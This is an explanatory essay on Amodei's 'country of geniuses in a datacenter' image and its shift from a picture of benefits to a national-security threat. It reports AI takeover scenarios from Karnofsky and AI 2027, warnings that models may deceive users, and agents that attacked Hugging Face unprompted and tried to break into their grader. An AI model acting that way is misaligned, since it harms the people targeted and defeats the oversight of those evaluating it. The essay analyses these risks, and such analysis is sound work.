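# The "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as a national-security picture of AI risk

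## Where the phrase comes from and what it describes

A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is Dario Amodei's phrase for a hypothetical AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies at once. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, one of the frontier labs (the few companies that train the most capable AI models). He introduced the phrase in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about the good such a system could do. He used it again in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology* to ask what a national security adviser should fear if such a country appeared.

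Amodei came to AI from the life sciences. The short biography on his website lists a doctorate in biophysics from Princeton, a research post at Stanford's medical school, and later the role of vice president of research at OpenAI, where he led the development of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He left in 2020 to co-found Anthropic. According to Fortune (2023), Anthropic's founding idea was that language models become more capable as developers add computing power, so developers must design them with safety in mind from the start.

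By 2024 people often took him for a pessimist, and he wrote the essay partly to correct them. He had said little about AI's benefits because he thought market forces would deliver many of them anyway, while the risks depended more on what people chose to do. He also thought an AI company that praised AI sounded like a propagandist, and he disliked the prophetic, science-fiction tone of much writing on the subject. The essay covers five areas: biology and health, neuroscience and mental health, economic development, peace and governance, and work and meaning. For each, he asked what might happen in the five to ten years after what he calls powerful AI arrives, if everything goes right. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, but for the essay he assumed, without arguing the point, that it would come reasonably soon. He called the rest educated guesses.

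### The six properties of powerful AI

Amodei prefers "powerful AI" to the more common "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which he finds imprecise and loaded with hype. He has in mind a model probably similar in form to today's large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, with these properties:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write difficult software from scratch and write extremely good novels.
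2. It has every interface that a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, the internet. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments or give people instructions, with more skill than the most capable humans.
3. It works by itself on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to, much as a good employee would.
4. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and could in theory design new ones for its own use.
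5. The computers that trained it can afterwards run millions of instances of it, and it takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work on unrelated tasks, or together in the way human colleagues do, perhaps with some groups of copies specially trained for particular work.

"Smarter" here means better at general problem-solving, which for Amodei includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. He leaves aside the dispute among psychologists over whether intelligence is one thing or several. The speed figure comes from a rough observation of 2024 systems, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty. In a week, a copy would get through ten weeks of desk work at 10 times human speed, or nearly two years of it at 100 times. These estimates apply only to desk work, and Amodei's own caveat about speed is that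 a copy may have to wait for the physical world or slower software to respond.

Ability, interfaces, autonomy and control of tools describe a single, extraordinarily good remote worker. The word "country" refers to the many copies of that worker. Amodei repeated the whole definition almost word for word when he returned to the subject in 2026.

### How one model becomes a population

A lab can train one model to do chemistry and then run many copies of it, whereas a university that wants a thousand chemists has to teach a thousand people. Training produces what is essentially a very large file of numbers, which the lab can load onto as many machines as it owns. Each running session is called an instance, or copy, and all of them start with the same knowledge and skill.

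The research group Epoch AI calls this the "train-once-deploy-many" property. It notes that labs commonly train a frontier model on tens of thousands of GPUs, the specialised chips that do the calculations, while each running instance needs only a few dozen. If training took 30,000 chips and an instance takes 30, the same chips can run 1,000 instances on the day training ends. That number is closer to the size of a big firm than a country, but the gap narrows because a few dozen chips can usually serve many sessions at once and labs keep building larger clusters. Amodei took his "millions" from the cluster sizes that people in 2024 projected for about 2027.

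An October 2025 estimate suggests that the order of magnitude was not absurd. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a range from 400,000 to 300 million, counting only tasks that AI could already do. However, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report, raises the possibility that better answers require more computing per copy, in which case the same chips would run fewer copies.

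More chips can also make each copy more productive, as well as increasing the number of copies. In Epoch AI's model of increasing returns, output is proportional to I × Tᶜ, where I is the computing power spent on running copies, T is the computing power spent on training, and c measures how far extra training can substitute for running more copies. A lab with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies, which doubles output, and can also put twice as much computing power into training the next model, which makes each copy more productive. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If c is exactly 1, doubling both I and T quadruples output. A human economy can also make its workers more productive through better technology, but it can't copy its best workers.

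Epoch AI acknowledges that the trade between training and running holds only within limits. The formula also assumes that twice the copies do twice the work, which Epoch AI lists among the unrealistic assumptions when it applies the formula to an economy run by AI. Twice as many chemists will not make twice as many discoveries if they share one laboratory, and most of the 2024 essay is about this problem.

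### What extra intelligence is worth

Amodei expected such a country to change the world at a speed somewhere between two extremes, varying by field. One extreme is the "Singularity", in which a superior intelligence improves itself and solves every scientific and engineering problem within seconds or days. The other is that real-world data and social habits already limit progress, so better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He borrowed a tool from economics to think about where between them the speed would fall.

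Economists call labour, land and capital factors of production. The marginal return to a factor is the extra output from one more unit of it, with everything else held fixed. Amodei's example is an air force, where more pilots don't help much once the planes have run out. He proposed treating intelligence the same way, by asking for any task how much being smarter helps, over what period, and what becomes scarce once intelligence is plentiful. The economics blog Marginal Revolution excerpted this passage that October in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024).

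His list of what becomes scarce has five entries.

The first limit on what intelligence can achieve is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and experiments often have to run one after another because each builds on the last, so a cancer cure may take some minimum time that no amount of thinking can shorten. The second limit is a lack of data. Particle physicists already have more theories than their accelerators can test, and greater intelligence would help them mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The third is intrinsic complexity. Small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only a fixed amount of time, and the next thousandfold improvement adds only the same amount again. Physical laws are the strictest limit. Nothing travels faster than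 light, and erasing a bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy.

The remaining limit, constraints from humans, covers laws, clinical-trial rules, people's habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both worked. Of the five limits, only this one depends on the AI being aligned, because a law on clinical trials, unlike the speed of light, binds only a system that obeys it. Amodei said explicitly that he had an aligned AI in mind, one that would not want to break laws or harm people to get its results. With a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, he said "we're back to talking about risks".

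"Even a new country of geniuses would hit up against these limits," Amodei wrote, but he expected several of them to loosen over time. A very capable system might find ways to learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals, or help to improve the trial system itself. This makes the framework harder to pin down, because nobody has ever put that much intellectual labour into a single problem, and it is difficult to say in advance which limits would remain. Amodei expected intelligence to be heavily constrained at first and then gradually work around the other factors, without ever removing them completely. For the same reason, he thought recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, would probably happen but matter less than people imagine, since a still smarter system would still need the same experiments to be run.

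### The biology case

Amodei worked this out in most detail for biology. He meant a virtual biologist that does everything human biologists do. It would choose the experiments, have lab robots or people carry them out (much as a senior scientist directs graduate students), and invent new methods of measurement. He was correcting what he called the most common misconception, that AI would only analyse data. Many biologists expect this, and if they were right, poor data would limit AI's usefulness.

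Amodei's central claim is that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most are broad tools, such as gene editing with CRISPR or cheap genome sequencing. He believes that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of these discoveries tenfold or more, for several reasons. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. The discoveries often come late. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes in general. Many began as side projects with little money. Most don't depend on one another, so many researchers could pursue them in parallel.

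This is suggestive, but it falls well short of a measurement. In hindsight, an idea always looks as if someone could have had it earlier, and scientists who make repeated discoveries may also have the best laboratories and the easiest access to funds. Amodei says the tenfold figure is his guess. He uses it to make his main prediction, that 50 to 100 years of biological progress will happen in 5 to 10, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He thought this progress could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer deaths by 95 percent or more, and double the human lifespan.

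He was open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although both average a hundredfold speedup. The difference is delay. Suppose that building an instrument, running the animal experiments and learning from what went wrong takes at least two years. A single year is then too short for one complete round of work, however many geniuses are available, while a decade has room for up to five rounds, each with thousands of projects running in parallel. More copies allow more projects at once but do little to shorten the longest chain of steps.

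Clinical trials look like the hardest bottleneck, and Amodei argued that much of their slowness comes from weak drugs. This is statistically sound, since a trial needs roughly four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large. A cancer drug that adds a few months of life therefore requires an enormous trial, while treatments that work very well get through faster. Regulators approved the COVID mRNA vaccines in nine months, and he thought two months would arguably have been enough. If a new drug took about a year from start to finish, and many went through at once, his five-to-ten-year timeline could still hold. Treatments for ageing would be the hardest to test that quickly because their effects unfold over decades, so he hoped for reliable biological markers that would show sooner whether a drug was working.

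### Growth, and where the optimism thins out

Amodei was less sure about economic growth, where human constraints and complexity matter more than in a laboratory. His "dream scenario" for the developing world was growth of 20 percent a year. Half would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help, as in the East Asian economies that grew about 10 percent a year in the late twentieth century, and half from the spread of new technology. He estimated that this would raise sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. It would take the full ten, because at that rate an income of about $2,000 per person would reach roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, and population growth would lower both figures. Corruption and weak institutions are also obstacles, and he did not claim that intelligence alone could remove them.

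He has kept to the middle position since. In early 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him for the episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90 percent, and predicted that its effects would spread through the economy extremely fast but not instantly. The obstacles he mentioned were routine. A company's lawyers have to approve the software, and someone has to change the security permissions.

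Peace and governance was the area where he saw no built-in tendency towards a good outcome. Better medicine helps nearly everyone, but conflict has opposing sides, and AI can strengthen either. He worried in particular that it would improve propaganda and surveillance, the tools of autocrats, so he used part of an essay about AI's benefits to propose that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in powerful AI.

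## From a promise of benefit to a threat: how the image was used, 2024 to 2026

Writers were already describing AI systems as a population, and worrying about it, before Amodei had a phrase for it. In June 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, published a blog post called "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined". He calculated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. If those copies worked together to disempower humanity, he argued, they could succeed because there were so many of them, even if no single copy was smarter than a capable person. This differed from the usual picture of the danger, in which one machine outwits everybody. Nobody commands the copies in Karnofsky's scenario, and he mainly wanted readers to stop dismissing the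 risk.

In "Situational Awareness", a long series of essays from June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner imagined something like 100 million automated AI researchers at work by about the end of 2027, doing a decade of research in a year or less. He expected the result to decide military contests between states, so he wanted the United States to reach that point before China, the labs to guard their secrets far more closely, and the government eventually to take charge of the work.

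By the summer of 2024, readers could already find descriptions of a population of AIs that might turn on its makers, and of another that a nation would use against its rivals. Amodei's "country of geniuses" has stood for both at different times.

### The entente strategy in the hopeful essay

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei mostly described the "country of geniuses" as working for everyone's benefit. But his "entente strategy", a plan for democracies to lead in AI, would give the geniuses' power to one side.

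In Amodei's plan, a coalition of democracies would try to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one. It would secure its supply of chips, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would then use AI to become militarily superior (the "stick") and offer AI's benefits to a growing group of countries that supported it (the "carrot"). He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology abroad. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the contest and taking the deal. At best, he hoped for an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union dissolved.

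The cures described in the rest of the essay are much of what the coalition can offer other governments under this plan. Amodei wanted the coalition to share its medicine and economic growth widely, but only with governments that backed its aims. Those that refused would also face a much stronger opponent.

Readers took very different things from the essay. EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* welcomed it as a "breath of fresh air". Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* also admired it, but noted that it held out the possibility of long-term hegemony for Western democracies.

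Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, warned in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the plan could end in disaster. He reported that the strategy was gaining ground among national-security and AI safety people, and that others privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China". He objected that a coalition gains nothing by winning the race if it can't control what it has built. He believed that labs were much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so a race would end with the AI in charge, whichever side finished first. He preferred safety standards that would let companies build useful, controllable tools but bar them from building AGI until they could show it was safe.

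Amodei assumed in his essay that the AI was aligned, and if that assumption holds, Tegmark's objection fails. But the assumption is harder to accept for a race than for a laboratory, because a coalition hurrying to stay ahead has less time to check it. Tegmark also argued in terms of American national security within days of the essay's publication, more than a year before Amodei asked readers to imagine themselves as a national security adviser.

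### A national asset, then a new state

By late January 2025, a Chinese "country of geniuses" also seemed possible. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had released models that came close to the best American ones in some respects and at lower cost, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia had fallen by about 17 percent. Many people wondered whether US controls on exporting advanced chips to China had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls now mattered more. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* noted that he had earlier co-written an op-ed supporting the controls with Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser.

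Amodei argued that when training gets cheaper, companies spend the same money or more on a smarter model rather than buying fewer chips. He expected AI that is better than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to have that many chips. He thought China could smuggle tens of thousands, but he doubted that anyone could hide trade worth $10 billion or $100 billion. China's ability to build such AI would therefore depend on whether export controls were well enforced.

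He then described two worlds. In the first, China gets the chips, and both it and the United States have what he now called "countries of geniuses in a datacenter". Even starting from parity, he thought, China could put more of its talent and money into military uses and might take a commanding lead. In the second, China doesn't get the chips, so only the United States and its allies have such countries, and they might make a temporary lead last by using AI to build better AI. Extremely fast scientific progress, the great hope of the 2024 essay, happens in both worlds, but Amodei preferred the second because only the United States and its allies would own the AI behind that progress.

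In a footnote to the essay, Amodei kept some of the earlier generosity. He wanted to deny China military dominance, not the benefits of AI in science and medicine, and he wrote that "everyone should be able to benefit from AI". But the chips that would run a million weapons designers would also run a million virtual biologists, so a country that can't buy them would get those benefits only if somebody else shared the results.

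In an interview from the same period, ChinaTalk's host Jordan Schneider asked how rapid AI progress could turn into national power. Amodei answered with the phrase from the essay about benefits, keeping the definition he had used when writing about medicine. He said the phrase described what all the companies were trying to build, and that he found it "very evocative for understanding the implications".

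The next month, after the AI Action Summit in Paris, Anthropic published a statement calling the meeting a missed opportunity. It wrote that possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030, people should think of AI's capabilities as "an entirely new state populated by highly intelligent people" arriving on the world stage. Anthropic presented this state as a newcomer that existing states have to deal with, and did not mention two rival countries or who would govern the new one.

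Anthropic's requests are less clear than its image about whether AI is something governments possess or a newcomer with aims of its own. Its request that democracies stay ahead and keep authoritarian governments from using AI for global military dominance fits the first view. Its warning that models may deceive their users and pursue goals nobody intended, even after training that looks innocuous, fits the second. It also asked for better data on jobs, since the same "country" could cause the largest change to the world's labour market in history. Anthropic made these requests eleven months before the essay that made the threatening version of the image famous, and they already combined the fear that a hostile government would control AI with the fear that AI itself would be disloyal.

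### Other people take up the phrase

Anthropic used the definition in its March 2025 recommendations to the White House for a national AI plan. It told officials to expect systems with the abilities of Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027, and asked for security testing of models, tighter chip controls, better protection for labs and much more electricity for datacenters. In April Amodei published "The Urgency of Interpretability", about research into what goes on inside AI models. He thought the country of geniuses could arrive in 2026 or 2027, before anyone understood how the systems worked. He considered it basically unacceptable for humanity to depend on systems it understood so little, and wanted researchers to move faster. He also argued that chip controls could help secure an American lead, which would leave some time for this research.

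The same month, Daniel Kokotajlo and fellow forecasters published "AI 2027", a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American lab. By June 2027 the lab has a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and most of its human researchers can no longer contribute much. The geniuses build better AI while the US government worries about China. A later model turns out to be misaligned. In one ending, the lab presses on because China is close behind, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the lab slows down and regains control. "AI 2027" thus combines both of the 2024 fears in one story, in which people ignore the danger at home because they fear a foreign rival.

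Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, presented the image to a general audience in a 2025 TED talk. He asked listeners to imagine a new country appearing on the map, with a million Nobel-level geniuses who never eat, sleep or complain and who work for less than the minimum wage. Harris said about fifty scientists of that quality had worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in a few years, and he asked what a million could do. The wartime project also needed a vast industrial workforce and large plants to produce uranium and plutonium, which no number of additional physicists could have replaced. Harris used the image to describe benefits as well as harms, and he mainly asked that societies not let competition dictate how they release the technology.

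Other leaders in the industry preferred a different picture or attacked this one. In a February 2025 blog post, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described AI on a similar scale but as co-workers, asking readers to picture one fairly junior virtual colleague, then a thousand, then a million. A million colleagues suggest a company's workforce, which hardly anyone would think of as a state with its own foreign policy. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the idea of a country of geniuses in the next couple of years as nonsense, because he thought language models were very good at retrieving answers but poor at inventing new ones. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, expected "a country of yes-men on servers", meaning excellent students who never question what they have learned.

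### January 2026: what does the country want?

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. Quartz counted the phrase 12 times in the essay and said that it "scans like a threat assessment".

In 2024 Amodei asked what the country could cure and how fast. He later kept the same definition but asked the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when such a country appears. The adviser's first worry is what the country intends. The others are that terrorists could use it, that a dictator or company could own it, and that it could cause disruption even if it is peaceful.

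Amodei also changed the country a little so that the new question would make sense. He gave it a population of 50 million, where earlier he had said only millions. He placed it "somewhere in the world", which makes it foreign to most readers, whereas the datacenter of 2024 belonged to whoever had trained the model. Its people now surpassed any "statesman" as well as any Nobel Prize winner or technologist. A country of biologists needs laboratories and trial volunteers, but statesmen are useful for dealing with other countries or dominating them. Amodei also no longer assumed that the country's people were loyal. He wrote that they might be completely obedient or have strange and alien motives.

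That last change matters most because the 2026 version makes the reader's doubt about the AI's loyalty part of the exercise. In 2024, a reader with that doubt could only object from outside, as Tegmark did.

Despite his alarm, Amodei asked only for limited rules while people gathered evidence on whether stronger ones were necessary, and he warned that badly drafted regulation could backfire. This may be why Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended his essay to Fortune readers more for its remedies than its warnings.

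The essay also spread the figure of 50 million. Hagens (2026), in *A Country of Geniuses*, pointed out that this is slightly more than the population of Spain. Nate Hagens, who writes about energy and resources, had already been describing fossil fuels as the equivalent of 500 billion human workers. He saw the country as a similar addition of cognitive workers, who could copy themselves and never lost concentration. He treated its arrival as an event for all of civilisation, "for better or worse". The image evidently works for people who care more about labour and energy than about war, although they now use the version with 50 million inhabitants.

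### June 2026: one hundred million, mostly in uniform

Five months later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* again described the country as something a nation could own. He wrote that anything close to a country of geniuses would be the main source of military and economic power for any nation. He imagined 100 million geniuses, with ten million each working on military strategy, making drones, weapons research, gathering and analysing intelligence, and general science, "and so on".

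He specified the work of fifty million geniuses and put forty million of them in defence or intelligence. The list is an illustration in a chapter on geopolitics, so it would be unfair to read it as his view of what AI is for. But it is very different from the virtual biologist of 2024. He thought a nation with powerful AI could be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen if the other nation was three years behind.

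The entente strategy also returned, in more detail but without the name. Democracies would share chips and chip-making equipment freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. They would defend each other, coordinate on safety, spread AI's economic benefits within the group, and admit other governments that met its standards. Members would keep their sovereignty but have to renounce AI-powered repression. The Decoder titled its article *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

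In the DeepSeek essay of January 2025, Amodei insisted that everyone should be able to benefit from AI, including people in authoritarian countries. In June 2026 he wanted membership of the coalition to become steadily more attractive and life outside it less so. He still hoped that the entire world would eventually join, but until then some of AI's benefits would be a reward for joining, as they were in October 2024.

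He had also grown more worried about an owner within the United States. He asked for a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and for limits on the US government's purchase of citizens' data, and wrote that neither governments nor companies could safely have sole control of AI. On safety he went further than in January, and asked for something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Independent testers would examine the most capable models, and the government could block their release. He argued that the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had removed any doubt that AI was now a strategic tool. He thought serious risks from AI acting on its own might soon follow.

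### Autumn 2026: a swarm

That summer, OpenAI agents, which are AI models that act on computers by themselves, attacked Hugging Face without being told to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited this attack as one of two events that had changed his mind. The other was that AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry. He now wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models.

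He used a different picture for the attack, describing the agents as a swarm that had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". They had sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the system that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

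The swarm and the country are both large numbers of AI copies, but a swarm is less like a state and doesn't need Nobel-level members. The agents at Hugging Face were models that already existed, and they were alarming because they coordinated on something nobody wanted. Amodei could now cite a real incident where he had previously needed a thought experiment. The incident did little economic harm, as he acknowledged, so the catastrophic part of the argument is still an extrapolation from a small event to a much more capable system.

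His plan had three steps. First, frontier labs would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that the only step Anthropic was taking alone let others check its work, and that actually slowing down always depended on somebody else. It also reported that he had raised the idea of an international speed limit on self-improving AI. He compared this to the SALT treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear missiles, and thought it barely possible. In January he had seen no way to persuade authoritarian governments to stop.

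In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei still opposed a halt, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build the technology first, and he still wanted to keep export controls while the United States talked to China about safety. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that he disclosed a delay in Anthropic's own training at the same time. By then the White House and several AI companies had adopted a different term, naming their September safety agreement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

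| Date | Text | What the country is | Who controls it | What the writer wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei's essay on benefits | A vast research staff | Its developers; in the part on peace, a coalition of democracies | Faster science and a democratic lead |
| January 2025 | Amodei on DeepSeek | A national asset, perhaps two of them | The United States and its allies, perhaps also China | Stronger chip controls |
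| February 2025 | Anthropic after the Paris summit | A new state | Unstated | A democratic lead, outside testing, data on jobs |
| April 2025 | Amodei on interpretability | A population that nobody understands | Its developers, imperfectly | More research into how models work |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues, "AI 2027" | The research staff of an AI lab | An American lab, which loses control in one ending | A warning, in the form of a forecast |
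| January 2026 | Amodei on risks | A new state of 50 million | Itself, a dictator or a company, depending on the worry | Limited rules, and more evidence |
| June 2026 | Amodei on policy | A national asset of 100 million | Whichever nation has it | Binding tests and a coalition of democracies |
| September 2026 | Amodei on pacing | A swarm of agents | Nobody | Slower progress and outside evaluators |

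### Did Amodei turn from hope to fear?

Amodei wrote about both the benefits and the dangers of AI throughout this period, so it is only partly true that he went from promising cures in 2024 to being frightened by 2026. Military superiority was already in the first essay, and the later essays contain a lot about medicine. In June 2026 he gave a chapter to speeding up drug approval, because new drugs typically spend seven or eight years with regulators and he feared that too many good ones would overwhelm the system. He opened his September essay with his father, who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and with his own early-stage cancer, which would have been untreatable fifty years ago. The AI blogger TheZvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, criticized parts of the January essay but found it "entirely consistent with his previous statements and work".

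Amodei says he wrote about benefits in 2024 because he thought neither enthusiasts nor safety advocates had given people anything inspiring to fight for. By 2026 he believed that politicians had gone from worrying about AI to seeing only opportunity, and he wanted to "jolt people awake". If he was countering the prevailing mood both times, the shift from benefit to threat is a poor guide to how his beliefs changed. He may have seen both the benefits and the threat all along and written about whichever he thought people were neglecting.

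Quartz read the January essay as also a positioning statement by the head of a company with a great deal to gain. Amodei may believe everything he wrote, even though Anthropic benefits if customers and officials see it as the responsible lab. His motives have no bearing on whether a country of geniuses would be dangerous, but they are a reason to want evidence from people who don't sell AI.

The approaching date also explains some of the growing urgency. In Paris the expected date was 2026 or 2027 at the earliest, in the January 2026 thought experiment it was about 2027, and in June 2026 it was a year or two away. The forecast hardly moved, but the time left shrank from a couple of years to perhaps one, so even someone whose opinions hadn't changed would have sounded more urgent.

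These explanations don't cover his view of how fast AI should be developed, which did change. In the 2024 essay, he wanted democracies to build quickly. In January 2026 he asked for limited rules, in June for the power to block a model's release, in September for slower progress, and in November for legal limits on its speed. He said that proposals to slow down from 2023 onwards had made little sense because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them, and that studying them would have been like doing human psychology on bacteria. By 2026 he thought the models were capable enough to be worth studying and were improving too fast for researchers to keep up.

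Controls on chips, however, stayed in every version, though the reason for them changed. In 2024 they were meant to win a race, in January 2025 to keep China from having its own country of geniuses, in April 2025 to buy time for research, and in 2026 to preserve an American lead while everyone slowed down. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States couldn't simply stop while China continued, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he had demonstrated it. He also asked why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and everything else that makes a nation strong.

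## The national security adviser's question, premise by premise

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei puts his question to the national security adviser of a major state, the official who has to assess a new danger and recommend what to do about it. The 50 million geniuses appear around 2027, and they take ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries manage. He gives the adviser five things to worry about:

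1. The country's own intentions. It may be hostile or it may share our values, and it might be able to dominate the world through better weapons, hacking, influence operations or manufacturing.
2. Misuse for destruction. If the country simply follows instructions, it is a country of mercenaries, and terrorists could hire some of its people.
3. Misuse for seizing power. A dictator or a rogue company may have built the country and may control all of it, which could be enough to dominate everybody else.
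4. Economic disruption. A country that only trades peacefully could still be productive enough to cause mass unemployment or put most of the world's wealth in a few hands.
5. Indirect effects. The country's inventions will change the world very quickly, and some of the changes could be destabilising.

Amodei thinks a competent official would then probably tell a president or prime minister that the country is "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century", or perhaps ever. He thinks it would be absurd to dismiss the threat, and complains that many American policymakers respond to AI in roughly that way.

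It is easy to agree with the imagined report without noticing that there was an argument for it. The argument is an analogy, and written out it goes something like this:

1. A population of AIs with these abilities may exist within a few years.
2. A human country with the same abilities would be a grave threat, even before anyone knew what it wanted.
3. The AI population would resemble that country in the respects that make it a threat.
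4. So states should treat the AI population as a grave threat and respond in proportion.

Amodei didn't set the argument out in steps. He warned that the analogy "is not perfect" because the geniuses' motives could vary far more than people's do. But if the argument holds without knowing the country's motives, that flaw barely weakens it, and any serious problem must be in another part of the argument.

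### Will there be such a population?

Amodei bases the premise that powerful AI may come soon mostly on scaling laws, the observation that models get predictably better at almost every measurable cognitive skill as developers add computing power and training tasks. By January 2026, he wrote, some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all of their coding to AI, which had struggled with primary-school arithmetic three years earlier. He thinks that if the trend continues, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years.

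Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who wrote a long response to the essay, agreed that progress was fast but thought this claim was plainly wrong. The same kind of extrapolation can give a later date. He estimated that if the length of software tasks AI can finish keeps growing at its usual rate, AI will need another five years to complete year-long projects with 80 percent reliability, and software is its strongest area. He put the chance of powerful AI at about 25 percent within three years and 50 percent within eight. In an interview with Patel, he said his median date for AI that outperforms all humans on the job was around 2033. TheZvi gave powerful AI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

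None of this defeats the premise, which only requires that such a population may exist soon. A 25 percent chance within three years would be enough for a national security adviser, who plans for many less likely events. The premise would fail if AI levelled off well short of the Nobel standard. Amodei accepts that this could happen and calls it the most obvious way for his concerns to turn out moot. A delay would affect the response more than the verdict, since a government that expects the country of geniuses in 2033 rather than next year has more time for research.

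### Is a strong newcomer a threat before it does anything?

For decades, scholars of international relations have debated something close to the premise about a human country. Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of the balance of power, thought states tend to join the weaker side because "it is the stronger side that threatens them", and Amodei's adviser reasons in much the same way.

The political scientist Stephen Walt disagreed with Waltz. In 1985 he proposed that states ally against the state that threatens them most, which may not be the strongest. In *Testing theories of alliance formation*, Walt (1988) argues that threat depends on power, geographic proximity, offensive capability and perceived intentions. He points out that in 1950 the United States produced about 40 percent of the world's output and the Soviet Union only 13.5 percent, and that American naval and air power was far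 superior. If states feared only power, Western Europe should have sided with Moscow. His 1987 book, *The Origins of Alliance*, uses the same theory to explain how the United States could form a coalition much stronger than the Soviet Union's.

Walt's four factors are a good way to find out how much of the threat Amodei argues for and how much he only implies by using the word "country".

Walt defines a state's power as its total resources, including its people, industry, armed forces and technology. Amodei argues that the country of geniuses would have the technology and the skill. Readers assume the rest, because a country of 50 million normally has factories, power stations and an army. A datacenter full of geniuses starts with none of these. Amodei says the best counterargument is that the geniuses have no bodies, and replies that they could take control of existing machines such as self-driving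 cars, speed up the development of robots, or pay and manipulate people to act for them. Plenty of people already act for someone they have never met. This is a fair answer to the claim that software can't affect the physical world, but a weaker answer to the claim that the country begins with little power, because each route takes time and most depend on people not noticing or not objecting.

Amodei gives almost no argument about proximity, placing the country only "somewhere in the world". States usually fear their neighbours more because distant targets are harder for armies to reach, but distance matters very little for software. Banks and ministries would probably be running copies of the same AI on their own computers. The picture of a foreign country may therefore understate the danger from proximity, although it also hides the fact that some government could send the police to the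 datacenter.

Amodei argues hardest for the premise that the geniuses would have offensive capability. He imagines swarms of millions or billions of armed drones, hacking that could breach any computer system, personalized propaganda that influences someone over years, and a "virtual Bismarck" to plan the strategy. A state with nothing comparable would be like mice at war with humans. He isn't sure that even nuclear weapons would deter a rival with these capabilities, which might find the submarines that carry them or disable the satellites that detect launches. He acknowledges that some of this may not be feasible. Nearly all of it comes from his discussion of governments that own the geniuses. A government already has the factories to build a billion drones, so the list is less convincing as a description of what the geniuses could do alone.

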